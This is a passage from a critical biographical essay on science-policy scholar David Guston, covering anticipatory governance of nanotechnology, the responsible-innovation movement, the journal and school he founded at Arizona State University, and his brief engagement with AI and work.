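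Guston credited Soddy with imagining several outcomes and discussing them in public while the science was still unfinished, rather than with a successful prediction, since events could have gone another way. He compared research to a jigsaw puzzle whose picture becomes real when the puzzle is finished. Once enough orange and black pieces are face up, the picture could be a pumpkin or a tiger. Polanyi would have finished the puzzle first, but Guston thought this was the moment to ask what happens if it is a tiger. He proposed judging such questions by their plausibility, a much lower standard than likelihood.

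He also went back to the transcript of the radio program. The listener had asked whether the truth of relativity made "any practical difference", and Polanyi had answered that the difference might be profound in the long run, and then compared general relativity with the medieval picture of the world. The 1962 anecdote was therefore wrong. Guston concluded that Polanyi was "covering for the autonomy of science". Polanyi may instead have honestly misremembered after seventeen years, but it is hard to believe that he had never connected relativity with any practical use, because Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discussed the idea of a chain reaction with him in the 1930s.

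The comparison shows that a scientist can think usefully about consequences without being able to predict them, but it is weaker evidence that doing so improves governance. Soddy persuaded neither the public nor his colleagues, as Guston acknowledged. Szilard had read Wells too, and understood at once what a chain reaction would mean. He tried to keep the idea secret, and in 1939 he got Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. His anticipation influenced policy by helping to bring the weapon about. Guston also chose a scientist whose fears came true and left out those whose equally plausible fears did not.

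### Foresight, engagement and integration

The center's version of anticipatory governance had three main components: foresight, the study of plausible futures; engagement, two-way exchange between researchers and the public; and integration, close collaboration between natural and social scientists. Guston argued that the three had to operate together, as an "ensemble". For example, citizens need scenarios to discuss, and social scientists in a laboratory need to know what citizens value.

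As part of its foresight work, the center wrote short scenes of future technologies based on the scientific literature and asked nanotechnology researchers to remove the technical errors. It also held three formal scenario workshops. One, which Cynthia Selin reported on in 2008, involved a laboratory developing a tabletop device to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. The device's engineers might not ask, for example, what a healthy person should do with a warning about a disease that may be years away. According to Guston, who directed the center, the workshop led the researchers to change the focus of their work. A second workshop, with a group trying to turn sunlight into liquid fuel, produced strategic guidance, but he reported no comparable change. The best evidence for the center's foresight work is therefore Guston's own account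 of one laboratory.

Engagement included surveys as well as meetings. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele of Wisconsin, Guston and four colleagues compared the views of scientists and the general public. The title of their paper in *Nature Nanotechnology* gives the main result, that scientists worried about some risks more than the public did. This counts against the idea that people fear new technologies only because they don't understand them.

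The largest exercise in engagement was the National Citizens' Technology Forum, held in spring 2008. Patrick Hamlett, Michael Cobb and Guston adapted the Danish consensus conference to the much larger United States by holding it at six sites across the country and linking them online. Participants considered the use of nanotechnology for human enhancement, meaning the improvement of healthy people's abilities. Guston concluded that a representative selection of lay citizens could reach "discerning judgments" about an emerging technology, and that Americans could organize good deliberation on a national scale. He accepted that there were reasonable concerns about the quality of the online sessions and the demands on participants.

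This forum was more ambitious than the 1997 panel in Boston, but it left the same difficulty unsolved. Guston asked who would run such a forum "with the goal of directly influencing policy". He answered that the center's job was to demonstrate the method and that others would have to put it into practice. That is a reasonable view of what a research grant is for, but in 1998 he had warned against continuing to hold citizens' panels without seeking an impact, and by that standard the forum only partly succeeded.

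Integration was mainly the work of Erik Fisher, who came to the center as a postdoctoral fellow. His Socio-Technical Integration Research project, with Guston as co-investigator and $543,000 from NSF, trained ten doctoral students, who carried out twenty studies inside laboratories in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Laboratory ethnographers traditionally observe and explain, but these students were also supposed to intervene by discussing the social side of decisions with the scientists as those decisions came up. Guston reported that scientists typically became more aware of their choices, that some changed their laboratory practice, and that contact often continued afterward. He wrote this before the grant ended, and he did not say how many of the laboratories changed or how much.

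These conversations could be unpredictable. In a smaller project, a team from the center met with a laboratory group five times in one semester to talk about ethics. The group's greatest concern turned out to be the treatment of its research animals, most of them primates.

### Objections and replies

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, disputed the center's whole approach to the future. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he granted that preparation is good. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant, which they can do because crashes and fires are part of the world they know. He argued that scenarios of emerging technologies are different because they describe a world that the technology has transformed. People in that world will have absorbed the technology into their lives and will judge it by values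 that have changed along the way. He thought it paternalistic to judge the technology for them now, and he thought that supposing anyone can steer the process encourages an illusion of control.

Nordmann also thought that looking to the future makes people miss what is already here. His example was fracking, an old idea that surprised policy makers and technology assessors who were watching for future energy breakthroughs. He wanted to keep scenarios but have people treat them as proposals for a different society, and ask only whether they would like to live in it, not whether it was coming.

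Guston had already replied to this argument in a 2013 book chapter, where he wrote of an "ethical ostrich that hides from the future to focus on the present" and may thereby help present injustices to continue. Nordmann quoted the remark and answered that rejecting anticipation leaves people free to imagine a better world and work toward it. Guston's remark does not really answer Nordmann's objection. Sergio Urueña (2022) of the University of the Basque Country gave a better reply. He agreed that anticipation leads to the problems Nordmann described if it means knowledge of what may come, but doubted that its advocates do, or should, understand it that way. He distinguished four modes of anticipation and argued that Nordmann had overlooked this variety.

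The center's record supports each of them in part. The workshop on the diagnostic device concerned a real project and the choices its engineers then faced, and the talks about primates dealt with the present. But Guston also made the kind of prediction Nordmann disliked. He told Physics Today that people would soon be able to carry everything in the Library of Congress in a brain implant no bigger than a sugar cube, but two decades later nobody has such an implant.

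Critics have also suspected that engagement serves to win acceptance for technologies that others have already chosen. An official could read some of what Guston and Sarewitz wrote in 2002 as advice on managing the public. They wanted early warning to help "avoid conflict, opposition, and backlash" and to find potential "showstoppers" before technologies were developed. But they also wanted public concerns to alter research goals, and by 2010 Guston was insisting that engagement become "less instrumental and more communicative".

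In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, Guston addressed the related criticism that the approach was too close to science and technology and shared their hubris. The article also addresses doubts that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern and that the public knows almost nothing about it. Guston concluded that giving a voice to people excluded from discussions of the future might not be a complete solution, but could help direct technology toward humane ends. This modest claim is probably correct. It would be more convincing if he could point to a project that researchers had abandoned because citizens objected to it. He had made that result less likely from the start by treating a ban as an extreme to avoid.

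The center's effect on policy is the hardest to establish. In 2010 Guston listed its dealings with the Environmental Protection Agency, the White House science office, the Government Accountability Office and officials in several other countries, as well as its work with Phoenix's planning department on the city's long-term plan. These contacts show interest, but he did not name a federal decision that changed as a result. In 2019 a team led by A. Radatz published an assessment of engaged social science in nanotechnology communities. Three of its five authors were Guston, Fisher and Elizabeth Corley, a co-investigator at the center, so it was not an outside evaluation.

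Guston acknowledged that the methods needed refinement and that scientists and policy makers would have to change their attitudes. Above all, he said, nobody had yet identified the incentives and political coalitions that would make universities adopt the approach. He took encouragement from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which had made commercial work normal on campuses that had been unenthusiastic about it. But the act offered universities income from patents, and anticipatory governance has no obvious equivalent.

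### After the center

Guston also warned in 2010 that NSF planned to end the program that funded both centers, and that an ensemble of methods needs large-scale funding. He remained director until the center closed in September 2016. CSPO, its parent consortium at ASU, puts the center's total NSF funding at about $13 million.

The approach survived in smaller projects on other technologies. From 2019 to 2023 the National Institutes of Health funded a $1.6 million study of how to prepare for genome editing, the deliberate alteration of DNA. About $504,000 of this went to a team at ASU that included Guston and Selin. Both were among the fifteen people, led by Dorit Barlevy, who wrote "Governing with Public Engagement" (2024), which proposes an anticipatory approach to human genome editing. Another paper on the subject, "Researching the future", traces the method to nanotechnology and describes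 how researchers now build scenarios. They aim to make the scenarios plausible and challenging, whether or not they are desirable, and do not offer them as predictions. Nordmann would still object, because he wanted people to judge imagined worlds by their desirability, not their plausibility.

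## Responsible innovation: the journal, the school and work on AI

Guston was using the phrase "responsible innovation" before he moved to Arizona, at first in the name of the "centers for responsible innovation" he wanted research universities to build. Stilgoe and Guston date this proposal to 2002 in *Responsible research and innovation* (2017). The $1,000 planning grant from Rutgers ran from July 2003 to June 2004. Guston's curriculum vitae lists a 2004 chapter, "CRIs in the Wilderness", in a book on the commercialization of American research universities, and a second chapter on the centers in 2007.

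### A third office for the university

*Responsible Knowledge-Based Innovation* (2006) was Guston's short reply to the sociologist Craig Calhoun, who had taken up the journalist Jennifer Washburn's accusation that commerce was corrupting universities. Guston doubted the accusation because the Bayh-Dole Act had been very popular in Congress, so universities that sold licenses were doing roughly what elected governments had asked. But he agreed that universities owed the public more, and he thought new conflict-of-interest rules would change little.

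Universities already had institutional review boards to protect the people who take part in research, and technology transfer offices to bring inventions to market. Guston objected that these duties "do not exhaust the concept of responsibility" and that no office dealt with the rest.

The new center would give social scientists and humanists a base from which to study, and if necessary criticize, their own university's science. Scientists who worked with it would compete better for grants, because NSF and NIH were asking for more attention to the social effects of research. Once enough universities had such centers, their staffs could form an interest group like the one technology transfer managers already had, which impressed state governments with its figures on revenue and jobs. Guston was thus proposing both an incentive and a political coalition, both of which he still found missing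 when he reviewed anticipatory governance in 2010.

He also showed that universities could use patents to protect public values. When Stanford licensed its patent on recombinant DNA, a basic technique of genetic engineering, federal safety rules applied only to researchers with federal money, but Stanford used the license to make private companies follow them too. The University of Wisconsin's patent foundation forbade licensees to mix its stem cells with intact embryos or to try to make a whole embryo from the cells. Guston acknowledged that such conditions might work only for very controversial inventions, and that a university affiliated with a religious order could use them to restrict a reproductive technology on doctrinal grounds.

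### What the term means

Stilgoe and Guston favor a 2013 definition by Richard Owen and colleagues, who described responsible innovation as looking after the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation" today. In this sense, researchers take responsibility for exploring effects that nobody yet knows and for asking whether they are trying to solve the right problem, whereas a court assigns responsibility for harm that has already happened.

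An invented example may show how this differs from research ethics. Suppose university engineers build a wristband that estimates how tired a warehouse worker is. A review board checks that the volunteers who tested it consented and were not harmed, and misconduct rules require the engineers to report their data honestly. The engineers can satisfy both and still produce a device that employers use to dismiss tired workers. Under anticipatory governance, the engineers would discuss that possibility with warehouse workers while they could still change the design. Responsible innovation includes such discussions but also places duties on people outside the laboratory. The university might put a condition in the license, as Wisconsin did, and the funding agency might ask about such uses before awarding the grant.

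Responsible innovation differs from anticipatory governance mainly in its reach. In a framework published in 2013, Stilgoe and colleagues called for anticipation, inclusion, responsiveness and reflexivity, or examining one's own assumptions. They wanted to connect methods that had mostly depended on volunteers, such as academic scientists, with the institutions and habits of the whole innovation system.

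The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version of the framework, and national funders in Norway and the Netherlands started responsible innovation programs. The European Commission made responsible innovation a theme across Horizon 2020, then its largest research program, partly to avoid more public opposition to new technologies. Europeans had rejected genetically modified crops, and a Dutch rollout of smart energy meters had failed over privacy concerns that officials recognized too late.

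Guston and his former doctoral student Walter Valdivia, of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote a primer for an American audience, *Responsible innovation* (Valdivia and Guston, 2015). They placed the idea between two better-known ones. Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against plausible and morally unacceptable harm even when nobody can estimate its probability. Advocates of "permissionless innovation" hold that regulating in advance is often inefficient and even dangerous. Valdivia and Guston valued markets, but they wanted government to be able to respond to "public value failure", in which a product succeeds commercially while damaging something people widely value, such as privacy.

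They asked scientists only to add "a habit of thought" about wider considerations to their laboratory routine. They also promised that responsible innovation would expand the options of researchers and businesses without constraining them. This is hard to believe, because Wisconsin's stem-cell license was a constraint, and a government that acts on a public value failure will usually have to stop someone from doing something profitable.

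The primer also proposed making responsible innovation part of corporate social responsibility. The management scholar Thomas Hemphill objected in 2016 that companies can easily manipulate corporate social responsibility. He preferred the idea of corporate citizenship, which he thought was based on better observation of how companies behave.

### The journal and the charge of vagueness

Hemphill's objection appeared in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*. Guston had founded the journal and edited it in 2014 and 2015. In the ASU News article *New journal focuses on intersection of ethics, society, new technologies*, he said that the idea was not necessarily new but that a research community was forming around it. He hoped the journal would "help solidify what responsible innovation can mean" in laboratories and governments.

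Jonathan Hankins, a member of the editorial board, reviewed the first issue for the Bassetti Foundation, an Italian body that promotes responsibility in innovation. By his account, Michiel van Oudheusden argued in the issue that the field's advocates talk too much about deliberation and too little about power. In this argument, advocates assume that discussion improves decisions, but participants also bargain over the terms of the discussion, and nobody can enforce its results in the policy arena. Guston had encountered this lack of enforcement with the 1997 citizens' panel. He later helped steer the creation of PAS 440, a British specification on responsible innovation that gives companies something definite to follow but is voluntary.

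In a 2015 editorial, Guston addressed the charge that the term "responsible innovation" was vague. People new to the term often asked him who could be against it, and some of his more combative colleagues complained that a term nobody opposed could not change anything. He replied by crossing responsibility with innovation to show the alternatives.

| | Less innovation | More innovation |
|---|---|---|
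| **More responsibility** | Responsible stagnation: meeting human needs without depending on growth and new technology | Responsible innovation |
| **Less responsibility** | Irresponsible stagnation: for example, collecting patents only to sue firms that innovate | Irresponsible innovation: for example, spending heavily on trivial products while serious problems go unattended |

Guston argued that responsible innovation was meant to counter irresponsible innovation, and that its competitor was responsible stagnation. He took responsible stagnation seriously because he agreed that innovation is not good in itself and that it had helped push the planet past its limits. But he argued that an economy redesigned to need less growth would itself require new knowledge and technology at every step.

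The table shows that someone could oppose responsible innovation, but it doesn't explain how to recognize irresponsible innovation. Guston conceded that recognizing it was extremely hard, because people with different interests will disagree about which innovations are trivial. He also accepted that his critics might be right that the term lacks force, but thought it could still be useful.

The journal did not settle what responsible innovation means. In *Responsible innovation scholarship*, a review of the journal's first decade and slightly more than 300 articles, Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024), including Guston, called responsible innovation "an underdetermined, contested, and encompassing concept". They listed more than sixty related ideas and approaches from the journal and considered this variety vital. The list includes research ethics, which Guston had called insufficient, and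 the precautionary principle, although he had denied that responsible innovation was an instance of it. A journal has good reason to admit many views, but the list would give little help to an official deciding whether a project counts as responsible innovation.

By then Guston had also studied the field as a sociologist might. *Understanding the movements for responsible innovation* (2019), which he wrote with his doctoral student Miles Brundage, used interviews and a literature review. It describes the field as partly a "scientific/intellectual movement", a group of scholars trying to change how others think. But the field's members also wanted to change how people outside universities behave, and Brundage and Guston found it hard to say where the field ended.

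### Responsibility in an American laboratory

From 2016 to 2019 Guston led the American part of RRI-Practice, a European Commission project that covered about a dozen countries. His team's share was about €139,000 of the project's €3.8 million. With Tess Doezema, a graduate research assistant, he studied how American scientists and government agencies understand responsibility. They held a workshop for people from across American research, interviewed researchers at ASU's Biodesign Institute, and ran two focus groups, one on gender and diversity and the other on open access, data and ethics.

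The Commission divided responsibility into five "keys": ethics, gender equality, science education, open access and societal engagement. ASU News' *Political developments complicate efforts in responsible innovation* reports that all five mattered in the United States but that responsibility for them was scattered. Laws and executive orders covered ethics, gender and diversity, and open access, while agencies such as NSF paid for programs in education and engagement. How strongly the institute responded to each key depended on the kind of policy behind it.

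The federal government had meanwhile reversed some of its policies on gender and transparency. Guston and Doezema found that these reversals did not seem to have affected the Biodesign Institute, where earlier priorities still guided the work. ASU News presented this as continued progress toward more open and inclusive science. It could equally mean that laboratories are slow to respond to federal policy, which would include any policy in favor of responsible innovation. The finding comes from one institute at Guston's own university, on whose advisory council he has served, so it is weak evidence about American laboratories in general.

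### The school

ASU's president, Michael Crow, began discussions of a new school in 2014, and the School for the Future of Innovation in Society (SFIS) opened in July 2015 with Guston as founding director. The school expanded the work of CSPO, a research center, and offered degree programs. In ASU News' *New ASU school to take more holistic look at innovation*, Guston said the school was planning for "the kinds of futures that we will want to inhabit". The new faculty included Andrew Maynard, who came from the University of Michigan to teach about the risks of innovation, and Jennifer Richter, who studied nuclear waste and the places communities give up to it.

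According to its first annual report, the School for the Future of Innovation in Society took over four existing graduate programs, so it did not have to recruit all its students itself.

| Program, 2015–2016 | Enrolled | Graduated |
|---|---|---|
| MS in Global Technology and Development | 104 | 28 |
| PhD in Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology | 26 | 2 |
| MA in Applied Ethics in the Professions | 11 | 5 |
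| Master of Science and Technology Policy | 10 | 7 |
| Certificate in Responsible Innovation in Science, Engineering, and Society | 2 | 1 |

About two-thirds of the 153 enrollments were in Global Technology and Development, which students could take on campus or entirely online. The certificate, designed for scientists, engineers and research managers, was closest to Guston's original idea. It attracted two people, including Evvan Morton, a doctoral student in sustainable engineering. A first year is too early to judge a school, but from these numbers, it seems to have been easier to attract students already interested in technology and society than the engineers whose habits Guston wanted to change.

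To reach students earlier, a faculty committee then developed 19 undergraduate courses. In fall 2016 the school began offering a BA and a BS in Innovation in Society, with a minor and a certificate for students in other fields. The BS required competence in a scientific, engineering or quantitative social science field.

Crow circulated a letter about the school on November 6, 2015, asking for ideas on what it should teach and study. Steve Fuller, a social philosopher at the University of Warwick, published a reply, *A Response to Michael Crow* (Fuller, 2015). It focused on the attitude to risk that a university should teach and hardly discussed the school's programs. Fuller thought academics were too precautionary and urged a "proactionary" approach, in which people try bold ideas in public, accept that some will do harm, and compensate those who suffer it. He criticized institutional review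 boards for treating research subjects as potential victims, and suggested that they might instead help subjects and researchers form joint-stock companies for their mutual benefit. He also wanted all new undergraduates to study courage.

Fuller and Guston agree on more than this vocabulary suggests. Both reject precaution as a general rule, and both want universities to influence the direction of innovation as well as supply it with labor. They disagree about review boards, which Guston treated as a model to extend and Fuller as an example of what had gone wrong. Compensation, which Fuller prefers to prohibition, works best when a harm is limited and its victims are identifiable. It works badly for released organisms that nobody can recall, or for a slight loss of privacy for each of millions of people. Even where compensation is possible, somebody has to estimate the likely damage in advance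 to insure against it, and that takes some of the foresight the school was set up to teach.

Guston remained director until June 2021 and taught a graduate course called Responsible Innovation in the fall of 2022 and 2023. The center he had proposed at Rutgers also came to exist in some form at Arizona State University, which has listed Erik Fisher, his former postdoctoral fellow, as director of a Center for Responsible Innovation within the school.

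### Frankenstein

Guston also tried to reach scientists and engineers through fiction. In 2013 he and Ed Finn, an ASU colleague, launched a project for the bicentennial of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, whose hero makes a living creature and then abandons it. They and Jason Scott Robert edited *Frankenstein: Annotated for Scientists, Engineers and Creators of All Kinds*, which MIT Press published in 2017. The notes were meant to get readers who make things to think about creativity and responsibility together. *Science* and *The New York Review of Books* reviewed the edition, favorably according to CSPO's *People*. Colorado College assigned the novel to its incoming students in 2018 and invited Guston to speak. The edition reached more readers than most work on science policy does, though that doesn't show whether it changed how any engineer worked.

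### Present posts and work on AI

ASU named Guston a Foundation Professor in 2017. In July 2020 he also became an associate vice provost in its Julie Ann Wrigley Global Futures Laboratory, the larger unit that now includes the school. He still held both posts in April 2026. ASU News reports that the project he leads on the future of research universities now has a grant from the Sloan Foundation.

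AI is a small part of Guston's record. No book, article or chapter in his curriculum vitae, which runs to about 2024, has AI in its title. The announcement of the journal did list AI among the technologies that responsible innovation covered, along with nanotechnology, synthetic biology and geoengineering. Guston has been involved with AI mostly through other people's research. He chaired the doctoral committee of Miles Brundage, who finished at ASU in fall 2019 and works on AI policy. He later co-supervised three postdoctoral fellows, Marjorie Xie, Nitin Verma and Akuadasuo Ezenyilimba, in an AI and society program that ASU ran with The New York Academy of Sciences and paid for from a presidential fund.

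Guston also led "Responsible Innovation in Facebook/Meta", a $100,000 project that the company funded from December 2022 to September 2023. The title does not limit the subject to AI. The project brought his ideas into a large technology company, where the primer had said they belonged. However, Meta was paying for a study of its own responsibility, so it had an interest in the findings.

On April 16, 2026, he spoke on "AI, work, and the public good" at a brewery in downtown Phoenix, at the invitation of Arizona Talks, a group that promotes civic dialogue. According to a brief summary in ASU News, *Guston's remarks on AI lead new salon format for Arizona Talks* (2026), he said that however transformative AI may be, technologies result from human choices and work largely because they are parts of systems. He said people make technologies for their own purposes, but the technologies often then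 need people's care and response. He also compared technologies to laws, because societies use both to pursue what they think is good. The summary includes no specific proposal about jobs and no view on the dangers of more advanced AI.

The comparison with laws goes back to the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1977 that technology is a kind of legislation and so needs something like the public participation that makes legislation legitimate. His argument would give employees a claim to be consulted before an employer installs an AI system that changes their jobs. It is hard to decide when to consult them, because an AI system, unlike a bill that is debated and voted on at a known date, may enter a workplace through a series of purchases and software updates, none of which seems important enough to put to a vote.
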